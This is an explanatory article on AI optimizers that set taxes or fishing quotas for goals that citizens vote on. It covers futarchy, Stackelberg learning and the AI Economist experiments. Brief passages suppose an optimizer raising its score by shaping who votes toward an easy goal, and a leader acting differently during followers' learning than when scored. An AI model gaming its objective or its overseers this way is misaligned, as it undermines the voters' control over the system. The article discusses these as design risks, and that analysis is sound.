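# Separating value-setting from optimization in AI systems that govern resources

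## Voting on goals and leaving the means to an optimizer

Separating value-setting from optimization is a proposed way of using artificial intelligence (AI) to manage taxes, quotas or shared funds. The people who live under the rules vote on a goal, and an AI optimizer searches for the rules that best achieve it. The idea combines an old division of labour in democratic theory with recent machine learning methods. Most of the evidence comes from simulated economies and from games that people played for money.

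A fishery is one example of this arrangement. In Alberta, Canada, managers can set a yearly catch limit for walleye, a freshwater fish, in about 30 lakes. Anglers may want as much fish as possible, a catch they can count on every year, or only very large fish. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024) trained an AI to decide how hard to fish a simulated walleye lake, separately for each aim.

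First they had to turn each aim into an objective, a formula that scores how good an outcome is. For total catch, the formula adds up the weight of fish taken over 1,000 simulated years. For a steady catch, it raises each year's catch to the power 0.6 before adding, so two years of 10 units score about 8.0, while a year of 20 and a year of nothing score about 6.0. The trophy formula counts only fish older than ten years.

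The best way to fish depended on the objective. If the rate had to stay the same every year, the best share of the catchable fish to take was 13.2 percent for total catch, 12.9 percent for a steady catch and 8.4 percent for trophy fish. For the trophy objective, a neural network that received both the estimated stock and the average weight of the fish learned to hold off fishing while an unusually large generation grew up, then allow a short burst of heavy fishing, in one case taking about three quarters of the catchable fish. This rule scored about 30 percent higher than the others. The researchers picked the three objectives themselves, whereas the proposal would have anglers vote on them.

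### One voting round

A voting round is one cycle of vote, optimization, behaviour under the new rules, and outcome. This version follows *Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which formalised the cycle as Social Environment Design.

Suppose each licence holder divides 100 points among total catch, steadiness and trophy fish, and the averages are 50, 30 and 20. A voting rule turns these ballots into an objective, such as a sum of the three scores with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But the raw scores run on different scales. In the walleye simulations, the best scores were about 250 for total catch, 400 for steadiness and 127 for trophy fish. Someone therefore has to decide how to rescale the scores so that the weights reflect the voters' priorities.

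The optimizer then tests quota rules in simulation and keeps the one with the highest score. After the managers announce it, some anglers fish earlier in the season, some drive to another lake, and some stop buying licences. In autumn, a net survey shows how much of the stock is left. The licence holders see the result and vote again, perhaps with different weights. Zhang and colleagues start each round from the state where the last one ended, so a badly chosen objective can do damage long after its term ends.

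A shared tax fund would go through the same cycle, with tax rates in place of quotas and hours of work in place of fishing trips.

### Welfare functions, mechanisms and learning

The walleye formulas score what comes out of the lake and ignore who gets it. A community that cares about the shares needs a social welfare function, an objective that combines the welfare of all members into one number. Economists call the welfare of a single person utility. Take three households and three possible quota rules, with invented utilities:

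| Quota rule | Utilities of the households | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 5, 1 | 16 | 50 | 1 |
| B | 6, 5, 3 | 14 | 90 | 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

An optimizer that maximizes the sum of household utilities, the utilitarian measure, picks rule A. One that maximizes their product, known as Nash welfare, picks B, because a very low utility for any household makes the product small. One that maximizes the utility of the worst-off household, the egalitarian or Rawlsian measure, picks C.

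*Optimal Voting* (2026) treats all three as cases of the power mean, which raises every utility to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the Nash measure, and as p approaches negative infinity, only the worst-off person counts. The right value of p can't be determined from data about the lake. The choice is put to a vote because, as *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes, economists established long ago that any welfare function rests on value judgments.

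The optimizer chooses a mechanism, a set of rules that determines who gets what based on what people do or report. Examples include a tax schedule, or a catch limit combined with a lottery for fishing licences. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) describe mechanism design as the study of how to direct wealth, information or power among people who respond to incentives, so as to meet a desired objective.

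The usual method of search is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. In the walleye case, the program receives a survey result for each simulated year and sets a fishing rate. The model of the lake then advances one year and returns a reward, that year's contribution to the objective. Over many repetitions, the program becomes more likely to make choices with high long-run reward. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues ran 6 million simulated years in a little under two hours. No real lake could supply that much experience, so the quality of the rule depends on the quality of the simulation.

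### Futarchy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed separating goals from means in a short manifesto, *Futarchy* (2000), with betting markets in place of an AI. Under the system, which he named futarchy, elected representatives would define and measure national welfare, and market speculators would say which policies would raise it.

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) rests on three assumptions. The first is that democracies fail largely because they do not pool the information that people already have. The second is that speculative markets pool information better than any other general institution. The third is that it is possible to tell, after the fact, a rich and happy nation from a poor and miserable one. In support of the second, Hanson could cite evidence that betting markets had been more accurate than major national polls in 451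 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections, and more accurate than Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales in 6 of 8 cases.

Hanson's placeholder for the measure of welfare was "GDP+", an improved version of gross domestic product. One simple form adds up the square roots of the incomes of different groups in the population. An extra dollar counts for more in a poor group than in a rich one, so the formula contains a view about inequality. More elaborate forms could include lifespan, leisure, the environment and happiness.

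Each proposed policy has two markets, both trading an asset that pays out in proportion to measured welfare. Trades in one market are refunded unless the policy becomes law, and trades in the other are refunded if it does. The price in each market is therefore an estimate of welfare under that market's condition. The policy becomes law when E[W|N], the expected welfare under the new policy, is clearly greater than E[W|Q], the expected welfare under the status quo.

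In an example from the online forum LessWrong, a trader named Joan thinks the welfare asset will be worth 140 if a policy passes. Henry thinks it will be worth 100, and sells Joan a conditional share at 130. If the policy fails, the trade is void. If it passes and Joan is right, she gains 10. If many such trades settle at 125 with the policy and 65 without it, the policy becomes law.

Hanson wanted to begin on a smaller scale. A company could compare its share price conditional on dismissing the chief executive with the price conditional on keeping them. A central bank could publish a formula, such as growth minus unemployment minus inflation over the next forty quarters, with a penalty for sudden changes. It could then let three markets decide each week whether to raise, lower or hold interest rates.

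The idea of using speculative markets to pool information had precursors in economics journals from 1971 on and in science fiction. Hanson was one of the architects of a similar project, the Policy Analysis Market, which ended in July 2003 after it was labelled "Terrorism Futures". He published the futarchy paper in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* in 2013, and the Ethereum Blog (2014) then took up the idea for organisations that run on blockchain software.

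### An AI in place of the market

Replacing futarchy's speculators with an AI leaves the voting half as it was, but it changes the other half more than it may seem to, because a single AI optimizer is much closer to an expert in charge than to a market. In *Futarchy*, Hanson considered the simpler course of putting experts in charge and rejected it. Experts in power might serve their own interests, and before long they would no longer be the relevant experts.

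A market has many traders who disagree. Anyone who spots a mistaken price can earn money by correcting it, and traders who are often wrong lose money and tend to leave. If a single optimizer has a faulty model of the lake, nobody stands to profit from finding the fault. The community would have to pay separately for an outside audit or a second optimizer to check the model.

But an optimizer has the advantage of generating proposals as well as judging them, whereas futarchy's markets only judge proposals that people bring to them. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues make a similar point about conventional fishery analysis, which compares rules that analysts wrote in advance and so cannot reveal a better one that nobody thought of. A committee probably would not have come up with the trophy rule.

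The optimizer can also affect the electorate. Its rules influence what people earn, what they experience before the next vote, and who remains to vote. If quotas drive away everyone who fishes for food, the trophy anglers who remain will vote for an objective that favors trophy fishing. An optimizer scored over several rounds could raise its score by shifting the vote toward a goal that is easy to meet, even if nobody intended this. A speculator might also lobby for an easier measure of welfare, but no single speculator has the optimizer's power to write the rules voters live under.

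### Four designs that combine votes with an optimizer

Voting on objectives is easy to confuse with three neighbouring designs. They differ in what the ballot decides and in what the optimizer maximizes.

| Design | What people vote on | What the optimizer maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on objectives | The formula | The formula that won |
| Voting on finished mechanisms | Complete sets of rules | Whatever its designers chose |
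| Training an AI to win votes | Rules, during training and testing | The number of votes |
| Electing the planner | Which AI sets the rules | A formula that its designers fixed |

Zhang and colleagues propose a framework in which people vote on objectives, not on tax rates. Koster and colleagues' experiments combine the two designs in the middle of the table. Groups of four people played an investment game for money, with ten rounds under one scheme for sharing the proceeds and ten under a rival scheme. They then voted for the scheme they wanted to play again, so they were voting on finished mechanisms. The players could judge from experience without putting their values into words, but they could choose only between those two schemes.

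The AI that designed one of those schemes was trained to win votes from neural networks that imitated earlier human players. Koster and colleagues chose this goal to avoid building researchers' own values into the system. So nobody decides in advance how much equality or productivity matters. The trade-off between them is whichever one wins the most votes, and anything else that attracts votes also raises the AI's score.

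*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy in which language models play both the workers and the planner that sets their taxes. In one version, the workers vote at the end of each tax year to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger, and the candidates write platforms to persuade them. Every planner has the same objective, which is the sum of the workers' utilities with each divided by that worker's pre-tax income, so the election can bring in a better or more persuasive optimizer but doesn't change what it optimizes.

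In the AI Economist, the best-known experiment in the field, the designers chose the goals without a vote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a planner that sets taxes to maximize either a welfare sum that gives more weight to people on low incomes or the product of equality and productivity. The results help show how well an optimizer can find rules, but they don't show how a community would agree on a goal.

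### The case for the split

Supporters base this division on what voters can reasonably know. According to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2017), the philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that ordinary citizens are competent to choose the aims of government but would have to become experts in economics, sociology and political science to choose the means. He would therefore have citizens define the aims and legislators devise the means. Hanson reached a similar division using more pessimistic evidence, such as the finding that only 29 percent of US adults could name their member of Congress.

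On this view, voters keep authority over ends, and experts serve them. Interviewed for Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (2023), Hanson observed that politicians already set general goals and leave specialists in agencies to decide how to carry them out. An optimizer with a published objective would at least make the goals explicit. A politician who promises to protect forests would have to publish how much weight forests get. Hanson regards this explicitness as futarchy's biggest weakness in practice, because people often prefer a politician who professes a goal to one who makes the full sacrifices needed to pursue it.

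Critics also doubt that values and beliefs can be separated so cleanly, and the fishery gives one reason for caution. When the objective was total catch, very different rules scored about the same. Fishing at a constant rate scored 237 and fishing in pulses scored 249, with a spread of over 20 points across simulations. Anglers who had voted for total catch might get either rule, although most would surely care whether they could fish every year. They could add steadiness to the objective, but only if they thought of it before the vote.

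Voters can also write too much into the formula. Hanson's example is a welfare measure that rises if the government builds a particular road. Speculators would correctly predict that the road raises measured welfare, and an optimizer would build it for that reason. Hanson proposes a norm against such specific terms, enforced by publicity and lost elections.

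## How an optimizer sets rules for people who respond to them

Unlike the fish in the walleye simulations, anglers and taxpayers change their behaviour in response to new rules, so an optimizer that sets rules for people has to forecast those changes.

Economists model this situation as a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934. A leader commits to a move, taking into account how the followers will respond when they see it. Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, call the leader's strategy "the best response to the best response". Here the leader is the optimizer, its move is a set of rules, and the followers are the people who live under them.

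A planner benefits from committing to its rules first only if it keeps that commitment. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) gives the example of two friends choosing a restaurant. Each gets a happiness of 2 from eating together at their own favourite, 1 from eating together at the other's, and 0 from eating alone. If they choose at the same time, eating together at either restaurant is a stable outcome. If one friend commits to their favourite first, the other's best reply is to come along, so the first gets 2 and the other gets 1. A planner that announces a low tax and raises it after people have done the work has broken its commitment, and people will soon discount its announcements.

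Zhu and Başar (2024), in *Revisiting Game-Theoretic Control in Socio-Technical Networks*, write the game with one follower as two optimization problems, one inside the other. With many followers it becomes:

- Outer problem: choose the rules x that maximize W(x, y\*).
- Inner problem: for each follower i, the behaviour y\*ᵢ maximizes uᵢ(x, yᵢ, y\*₋ᵢ).

W is the objective, uᵢ is the follower's own utility, and y\*₋ᵢ is what everyone else does. The inner condition means that no follower can gain by being the only one to change behaviour, so the followers' responses form a Nash equilibrium. Rules and responses that solve both problems together form a Stackelberg equilibrium. Followers maximize their own utility even if they voted for W. For example, a worker who voted for equality may still work fewer hours when the tax goes up.

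In the Social Environment Design framework, Zhang and colleagues also cap how far the new rules may depart from the current ones. Such a cap limits the damage from a bad forecast but slows improvement.

### A flat tax on three workers

A small economy with three workers, who earn 1, 2 and 3 per hour, shows how the two problems are connected. Each worker's utility is income minus half the square of hours worked, so every extra hour is more tiring than the last. The optimizer sets a flat tax rate t and returns the revenue in equal shares. Each worker stands for a large group of people, so nobody expects to get their own tax back through their share.

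The first step is to solve the inner problem, which is how many hours a worker chooses to work at tax rate t. A worker with wage w who works l hours keeps (1 − t)wl after tax and receives a share S, so utility is (1 − t)wl + S − l²/2. One more hour raises utility by (1 − t)w through pay and lowers it by l through effort. The worker does best by working until the two are equal, at l = w(1 − t).

The optimizer can now replace hours with this formula. A worker earns w²(1 − t) before tax. The average of 1, 4 and 9 is 14/3, so each share is (14/3)t(1 − t). The utility of a worker with wage w is therefore

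u = w²(1 − t)²/2 + (14/3)t(1 − t).

The best tax rate, t, depends on the objective. Mean utility simplifies to (7/3)(1 − t²), which is highest when t is 0. A unit of income is worth the same to everyone in this economy, so redistribution doesn't raise the mean, while the tax discourages work. If the objective is the utility of the worst-off worker, who always has wage 1, the best rate is 11/25, or 0.44. If the two objectives are weighted equally, the best rate is 11/39, or about 0.28.

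| Objective | Tax rate | Utility, wage 1 | Utility, wage 2 | Utility, wage 3 | Mean | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean welfare | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.50 | 2.33 | 14.0 |
| Equal blend | 0.28 | 1.20 | 1.98 | 3.26 | 2.15 | 10.1 |
| Worst-off worker | 0.44 | 1.31 | 1.78 | 2.56 | 1.88 | 7.8 |

An optimizer that ignored the inner problem would assume that everyone works the same hours with a tax as without one. To help the worst-off worker, it would choose a rate of 50 percent. If hours stayed the same, this rate would give all three workers a utility of 2.33 without reducing total utility. In fact, they would halve their hours and end up with 1.29, 1.67 and 2.29. The chosen rate is close to the right one, and the mistake lowers the worst-off worker's utility by only about 0.02. But anyone who had voted for the objective because of that forecast would have good reason to feel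 misled.

### How this differs from one-shot mechanism design

Zhu and Başar treat classical mechanism design as a special form of Stackelberg game. The participants have private information, which economists call their type, and the mechanism works from what they report. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if it gives people a reason to report truthfully. The revelation principle lets the designer concentrate on rules that ask people for their type directly.

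The example of the three workers shows why private information is an obstacle. If the optimizer knew everyone's wage, it could leave work untaxed, collect a fixed 2.17 from the worker with wage 3, and pay 1.83 and 0.33 to the other two. All three would have a utility of 2.33, far above the 1.31 that the best flat tax gives the worst-off worker. But the worker with wage 3 could earn 1 in a third of an hour, pass for a worker with wage 1, collect the 1.83 and end up with a utility of 2.78. Nobody would then pay the 2.17 that funds the other two payments. The flat tax has a worse result in theory, but the optimizer can apply it knowing only what people earn.

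In the classical problem, people typically report once, the rule stays fixed, and the designer looks for an exact formula for the best rule. Zhang and colleagues want to handle an economy in which people act over many periods and their choices change later conditions. Their optimizer keeps looking for better rules, but they don't claim that the rules it finds are optimal. Their approach is more realistic, but it lacks the proofs that make a well-designed auction dependable.

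### When the same rules allow several outcomes

Each of the three workers has one best choice, whatever the others do. In many settings, the best choice depends on what other people choose, and the same rules can then have more than one equilibrium.

Suppose three fishing boats each owe a levy, and a single inspector can catch only one boat that fails to pay. That boat must pay the levy and loses fishing time worth 20. If the levy is 15, a boat that cheats alone is certain to be caught and loses 35. If all three cheat, each has a one-in-three chance of being caught, so cheating costs 11.67 on average, which is less than paying. Everyone paying and everyone cheating are therefore both stable, but the fund receives 45 if everyone pays and only 15 if everyone cheats. If the levy is 9, cheating costs at least 9.67 on average whatever the others do, so everyone pays and the fund receives 27.

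An optimistic leader assumes that followers will settle on the equilibrium the leader likes best, so it sets a levy of 15 and expects 45. A pessimistic leader plans for the equilibrium it likes least, sets the levy at 9 and gets 27.

Much of the literature takes the optimistic view, as do Zhang and colleagues in their formal definition. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) call this wishful thinking and warn that it can end in disaster for the leader. One reason they give is that the leader's favourite equilibrium may be bad for the followers. Here, all three boats do better when they all cheat than when they all pay, so it would be odd to count on them choosing to pay.

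Even a pessimistic leader's plan can fail if people do not always choose their best response. A levy of 9.9 would bring in 29.7, but cheating would cost only 0.07 more than paying, and a careless captain might not notice the difference. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) therefore let the leader plan for the worst response within some margin of a follower's best. With a margin of 1, the highest safe levy for the boats is 8.5, which brings in 25.5.

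Gan and colleagues prove that a robust solution of this kind always exists in games with one follower. Under a mild condition, the leader loses little from this protection when the margin is small. But the robust solution is much harder to compute, and approximating it closely is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

*Pure or Unstable* (2026) finds that in almost all games, an optimal commitment to one definite action is stable. If the optimal commitment is random, as with random audits, a follower can make the leader much worse off at a tiny sacrifice to itself. This favours published tax rates over lotteries, at least where the two score about the same.

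### Learning at two speeds

In a realistic economy, nobody can write down the followers' best response as a formula. The usual substitute is two-level reinforcement learning, in which simulated people learn how to live under the rules while the optimizer learns which rules score well.

The optimizer and the simulated workers adapt at the same time, which can mislead the optimizer. If it raises the tax and checks the result immediately, the workers are still working their old hours, so the tax appears not to reduce work. The optimizer then repeats the error that led to the 50 percent rate. The standard remedy is to let the workers (the followers) learn much faster than the optimizer (the leader), so that they have almost finished adapting before it changes the tax again.

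Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 result that common gradient methods, which improve a rule by small steps, can reach a local Stackelberg equilibrium if the leader learns much more slowly than the follower. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) had already given convergence guarantees for learning that starts close enough to a stable equilibrium. At a local equilibrium, no small change to the rules would help, but a very different tax system might still be better.

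The AI Economist, a well-known system, does not meet even these conditions. Its planner and workers learned at the same time. Gerstgrasser and Parkes point out that this training does not guarantee a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the workers did not finish adapting to each tax schedule.

### The Stackelberg POMDP

Gianluca Brero and colleagues found a way to turn the two-level problem into an ordinary learning problem for the leader alone, by making the followers' learning part of the leader's environment. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method in full. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of one agent that acts step by step with incomplete information.

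Each training episode has two phases. In the response phase, the followers adapt to the leader's rules by querying what the leader would do in particular situations, and the leader receives no reward. In the reward phase, the followers stop adapting and a new game begins, in which the leader receives its reward. The followers can adapt by any method that learns about the rules only through these queries, and they need not reach an equilibrium.

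Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the best policy in this one-agent problem is also the best commitment against followers who adapt in that way. The proof requires the leader to behave identically in both phases whenever it sees the same situation. Otherwise, the leader could set low taxes while the followers learned and high ones once the score counted. The researchers therefore don't let the leader remember the followers' questions, though it may remember what has happened in the game.

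The researchers score the leader only after the followers have adapted, because otherwise it might choose rules that work well during the adjustment but poorly afterwards. A real government might well care about the adjustment too, as the researchers acknowledge, because people have to live through it.

In one experiment, the leader sells a single item to one of two buyers and wants it to go to the buyer who values it more. One buyer's value is 0.2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 1. The other's is 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. If the leader can only make take-it-or-leave-it offers one after another, it can achieve an average value of at most 0.380. When each buyer could first send one of two messages, all 25 training runs produced rules that reached 0.440, the highest possible average. The buyers could send misleading messages, but under these rules they gained nothing by doing so.

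A second experiment concerned an online marketplace where sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices high. The platform chose which sellers to display, without knowing their costs. The learned display rules raised consumer surplus, the benefit to buyers minus the price they pay, by an average of 8.4 percent over the best fixed price cap. However, five of the 25 runs produced less surplus than the cap, and a simple hand-written rule that rewarded undercutting beat the average run.

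### Followers trained in advance

Letting followers learn from scratch in every episode takes a lot of computation. Having them jump straight to their best response takes less, but Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that two standard learning methods can then fail to find the leader's best policy.

Their explanation uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating the other but both do better if they cooperate. A leader can secure cooperation by threatening to retaliate. If the follower always cooperates from the start, the leader never carries out the threat and so gets no information about its value. Learning can then weaken the threat. The same could happen to a fine that nobody ever pays.

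Their alternative is to train a follower in advance against many random leaders. Before each game, the follower asks the leader a few fixed questions. In the prisoner's dilemma, three are enough: what do you do first, what do you do if I cooperated, and what do you do if I cheated? The follower uses the answers to identify which kind of leader it faces and responds accordingly, without further training. This is called meta-learning, because the follower has learned how to adapt to new rules.

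Across 12 repeated two-player games, the method needed about 50,000 steps to come close to the best possible score. An earlier method's published final scores were similar, but they came after 1.28 billion steps. These games have only five possible situations, though, so the answers to a handful of questions describe the leader completely, while describing a tax code would take many more.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended the approach to a version of the video game *Space Invaders* in which two players trade ammunition. The average price was 0.656 when the seller was the leader and 0.235 when the buyer was, so the player who committed first got most of the gains from trade. Their pre-trained model handles one follower at a time, and they leave the case of several followers who react to one another for future work.

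### Many followers and what researchers can guarantee

A computer can efficiently find the leader's best commitment when there is one follower and a short list of possible actions. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues report that the problem can be NP-hard for a pessimistic leader with only two followers, because the leader must work out how the followers will react to each other as well as to the rules.

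Private information makes this harder. If 30 people can each be one of two types, there are more than a billion possible combinations. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies a leader that knows what each type wants but must learn over repeated rounds how common each combination is, and bounds how much the leader loses while learning.

Other recent guarantees depend on simplifying the population. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) assumes that the followers' game is strongly monotone, which rules out the multiple equilibria in the boat example. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (Zeng, Evans and colleagues, 2025) replaces the population with infinitely many identical followers, none of whom can individually affect the total. Its algorithm provably approaches a point where small changes to the rules no longer help, and it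 beat earlier methods in several simulated economies. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) bounds the error after a limited amount of computation, for one leader and one follower.

In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) considers a leader and a follower who are both still learning. The leader first finds out which payments change the follower's behaviour, then uses those payments to steer the follower. The average welfare loss per round shrinks towards zero if the way the follower learns and explores meets certain conditions.

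None of these four results covers the case of a tax authority, which faces thousands of different people who hold private information and react to one another. The Stackelberg POMDP allows for such a population, but its theorem describes the best policy without guaranteeing that training will find it.

### Learning a model of the followers

All of these methods need followers to practise on, but experiments on real people are slow, expensive and sometimes harmful. An optimizer can instead learn a model of the population from a limited number of observations and do most of its practice on that model.

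Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, built a system of this kind that also infers people's hidden traits, such as skills and preferences. One part estimates each person's traits from complete records of behaviour. A second part uses those estimates to predict how the population will respond to a given rule. Because a complete record is not available until events end, a third part learns to estimate the traits from what has happened so far. The optimizer then trains on a mixture of real and predicted histories.

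The researchers tested the system on three problems. In the first, it placed five facilities on a grid for eight simulated residents with different preferences. In the second, it grouped four simulated workers into teams without knowing what each could produce. On both, it scored higher than the other learning methods and needed less experience.

The third test used the AI Economist's simulated economy, with four workers whose building skills were hidden from the planner. The planner could change taxes every 100 steps in each 1,000-step run. Compared with a planner that learned without a model, the new system achieved about the same productivity and much more equality. A planner whose model ignored hidden traits also tried to increase equality, but productivity fell sharply. This suggests that a poor model can be worse than none, though a test with four simulated workers is thin evidence.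 The researchers say that handling very large populations and interpreting the inferred traits remain unsolved problems.

### What goes wrong when the model is wrong

An optimizer searches for high scores, and some of the highest may come from errors in its model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that a leader may exploit such errors in training and then fail when real people respond differently. Their marketplace experiment shows how closely a rule can fit one kind of follower. At the lower of the two cost levels, one of the best-performing learned rules led sellers to the lower price in all 25 tests, compared with 20 for the hand-written rule. The rules differed only in how they treated sellers who charged unequal prices, which affected what the sellers' pricing programs experienced as they learned. The researchers do not know whether the advantage would remain if sellers switched to another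 program.

People may also mislead the optimizer on purpose. A worker who knows the planner estimates skill from earnings can work short hours for a while to look less skilled. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a follower that knows how the leader learns and has a limited budget for distorting its behaviour. With a small budget, the leader's total loss over T rounds grows very slowly, as the logarithm of T. With a larger budget, the loss grows in proportion to the budget, until the leader loses something in every round. No learning method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

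In *When the Correct Model Fails*, Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025) study games in which the leader corrects its model of the follower partway through. They prove that a leader who starts with a wrong model sometimes does better over the whole game than one who has the correct model from the start. Their simulations of collision avoidance suggest that this is not just a rare exception. Relying on this effect when setting taxes would still be reckless.

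The more ordinary danger is that the model leaves out something people can do. Suppose the best-paid worker, whose wage is 3, can move away and have a utility of 3 elsewhere. At the 44 percent tax, this worker gets only 2.56 and leaves. The shared payment shrinks, and the worst-off worker ends up with 0.77 instead of the predicted 1.31. If the model included the option to leave, the optimizer would set the tax at 34 percent, which keeps the best-paid worker and gives the worst-off 1.27. The lower rate would be safer even if it were uncertain whether anyone would leave at 44 percent, because it lowers the worst-off worker's utility by 0.04 if nobody would and raises it by 0.49 if somebody would.

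## What the AI Economist experiments found

The AI Economist is the founding experiment on optimization as a job separate from value-setting. Researchers at Salesforce and Harvard built a simulated economy in which a neural network set income tax rates to maximize an objective they gave it. Simulated workers learned to earn a living under those rates. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version, which the researchers also tested on people. The same group tested a revised version more thoroughly in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), published in *Science Advances*.

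### The Gather-Trade-Build economy

The simulated world, Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid of 25 by 25 squares for four workers, or 40 by 40 for ten. Workers collect wood and stone and trade them for coins. They can also use one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house, which pays the builder between 10 and 30 coins depending on skill. Moving, gathering, trading and building all take effort. A worker's utility rises with the coins it holds and falls with the effort it has spent. Each extra coin adds less utility than the last.

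The workers developed occupations without being programmed to. Those with little building skill learned to gather materials and sell them, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build.

Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year, the optimizer sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the same rates apply to every worker. The researchers copied the brackets from the 2018 US federal income tax, with one coin standing for 1,000 dollars. Each rate can be any multiple of 5 percent from 0 to 100, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year, the revenue is divided equally among all workers. The optimizer can see market prices and what everyone owns and earns, but not how skilled anyone is.

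### Two objectives

The researchers wrote two objectives and trained a separate optimizer for each. One objective multiplies equality by productivity, which is the total number of coins. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, and runs from 0 when one worker owns everything to 1 when all own the same amount.

If four workers hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, equality is 0.67 and the score is about 67. If they hold 20 coins each, the score is 80, although the total is a fifth lower. A 1 percent rise in equality raises the score as much as a 1 percent rise in output, and the formula leaves out how hard anyone worked.

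The other objective adds up the workers' utilities, weighting each by the inverse of the worker's income, so someone with a tenth of another worker's income gets ten times the weight. Zheng and colleagues called this objective utilitarian in 2022, although the word normally means counting everyone equally. In 2020, they had listed "utilitarian" and "inverse income-weighted" as separate objectives, and the utilitarian one used equal weights.

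The difference is large, as the earlier example of three workers with wages of 1, 2 and 3 shows. With equal weights, the best flat tax was zero. Each worker's earnings before tax are proportional to the square of the wage, so the inverse-income weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/4 to 1/9. The lowest-paid worker gets 73 percent of the total weight, and the best tax rises to about 35 percent, much closer to the 44 percent that is best for the worst-off worker alone.

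Anyone who voted for a "utilitarian" objective in the usual sense would therefore get a very different tax. There may be good reasons to give poorer people extra weight, but this is a value judgment that the label hides. The definition of income is also unclear. The main text of the 2022 paper refers to income before tax, but the formula uses the coins each worker holds, which include the shared tax revenue.

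### Why training is unstable

At the start of training, workers act almost at random. They spend effort on every move and rarely finish a house. If a random tax then takes most of the little they earn, they learn to do nothing. The optimizer can't learn which taxes work well when the workers are idle.

Zheng and colleagues deal with this by introducing the difficulties one at a time, a method known as curriculum learning. For the first 50 million steps there is no tax, and the penalty for effort rises gradually. Taxes then begin under a cap that rises slowly, from 10 to 100 percent in the 2020 version.

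At first, the optimizer also receives a large bonus for setting varied, unpredictable rates, a technique called entropy regularization. The workers therefore experience many schedules and learn to respond to each. As the bonus shrinks, the optimizer settles on schedules that score well. If the bonus shrinks too quickly, the optimizer fails to improve, because its score still reflects the mistakes of inexperienced workers. The phase with taxes lasts a billion steps. Even with these precautions, the optimizer's score fluctuates during early training.

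### Comparison with the Saez tax

The main rival was the Saez tax, the schedule given by Emmanuel Saez's formula from optimal tax theory. The marginal rate at a given income is

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

*G* is the average weight the objective gives to people above that income, and *a* describes how incomes are distributed around that income. The elasticity, *e*, is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1 percent. The more strongly people respond to taxes, the lower the rate should be.

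The formula assumes that people make a single decision about how much to work and that nobody's choice affects anyone else. The researchers first tested the optimizer in an economy of this kind, with 100 workers and one step. It found almost the same tax schedule as the formula and achieved the same welfare, so the training method can find the right answer when one is known from theory.

Gather-Trade-Build breaks both assumptions. On a map where workers could reach every region, the optimizer beat the Saez tax by these margins:

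| Workers | Inverse-income-weighted welfare | Equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 8 percent | over 12 percent |
| 10 | 2 percent | 8.6 percent |

The figures are averages over ten training runs, and the differences are statistically significant. The optimizer also beat an economy without taxes and a version of the US federal schedule. On four other maps, water cut some of the ten workers off from the wood. The optimizer also came first on these maps, although on one its lead over the US schedule in equality times productivity was not significant.

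The welfare gain fell from 8 percent in a population of four to 2 percent in a population of ten. Two population sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results are a weak basis for predictions about a country.

### The learned tax schedule

The learned schedule for four workers had its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on the neighbouring brackets, 9 to 39 and 160 to 510. In contrast, US federal rates rise with income, and the Saez rates in this economy mostly fall.

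Part of the logic of the learned tax schedules is familiar from tax theory. A marginal rate applies only to income inside its bracket. A builder who earns 300 coins pays the high rate on 121 of them but a low rate on the next coin, so extra work remains worthwhile. Still, Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules.

Under these taxes, the less skilled workers earned 9 percent more from trading, and the most skilled worker transferred 46 percent more to the others. Trade also spread the effects of a tax to workers who never paid it. The two least skilled workers never reached the bracket between 204 and 510 coins, but they earned less when its rate rose, because the most skilled worker bought less wood and stone from them and prices fell.

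### Elasticity and the Saez formula

The Saez formula leaves out such effects, which makes it hard to choose the right elasticity. The researchers estimated it conventionally, by imposing different flat taxes and measuring how total income changed, and got about 0.87. They then tried a range of values in the formula and trained workers under each resulting tax. Welfare was highest with a value of about 3.

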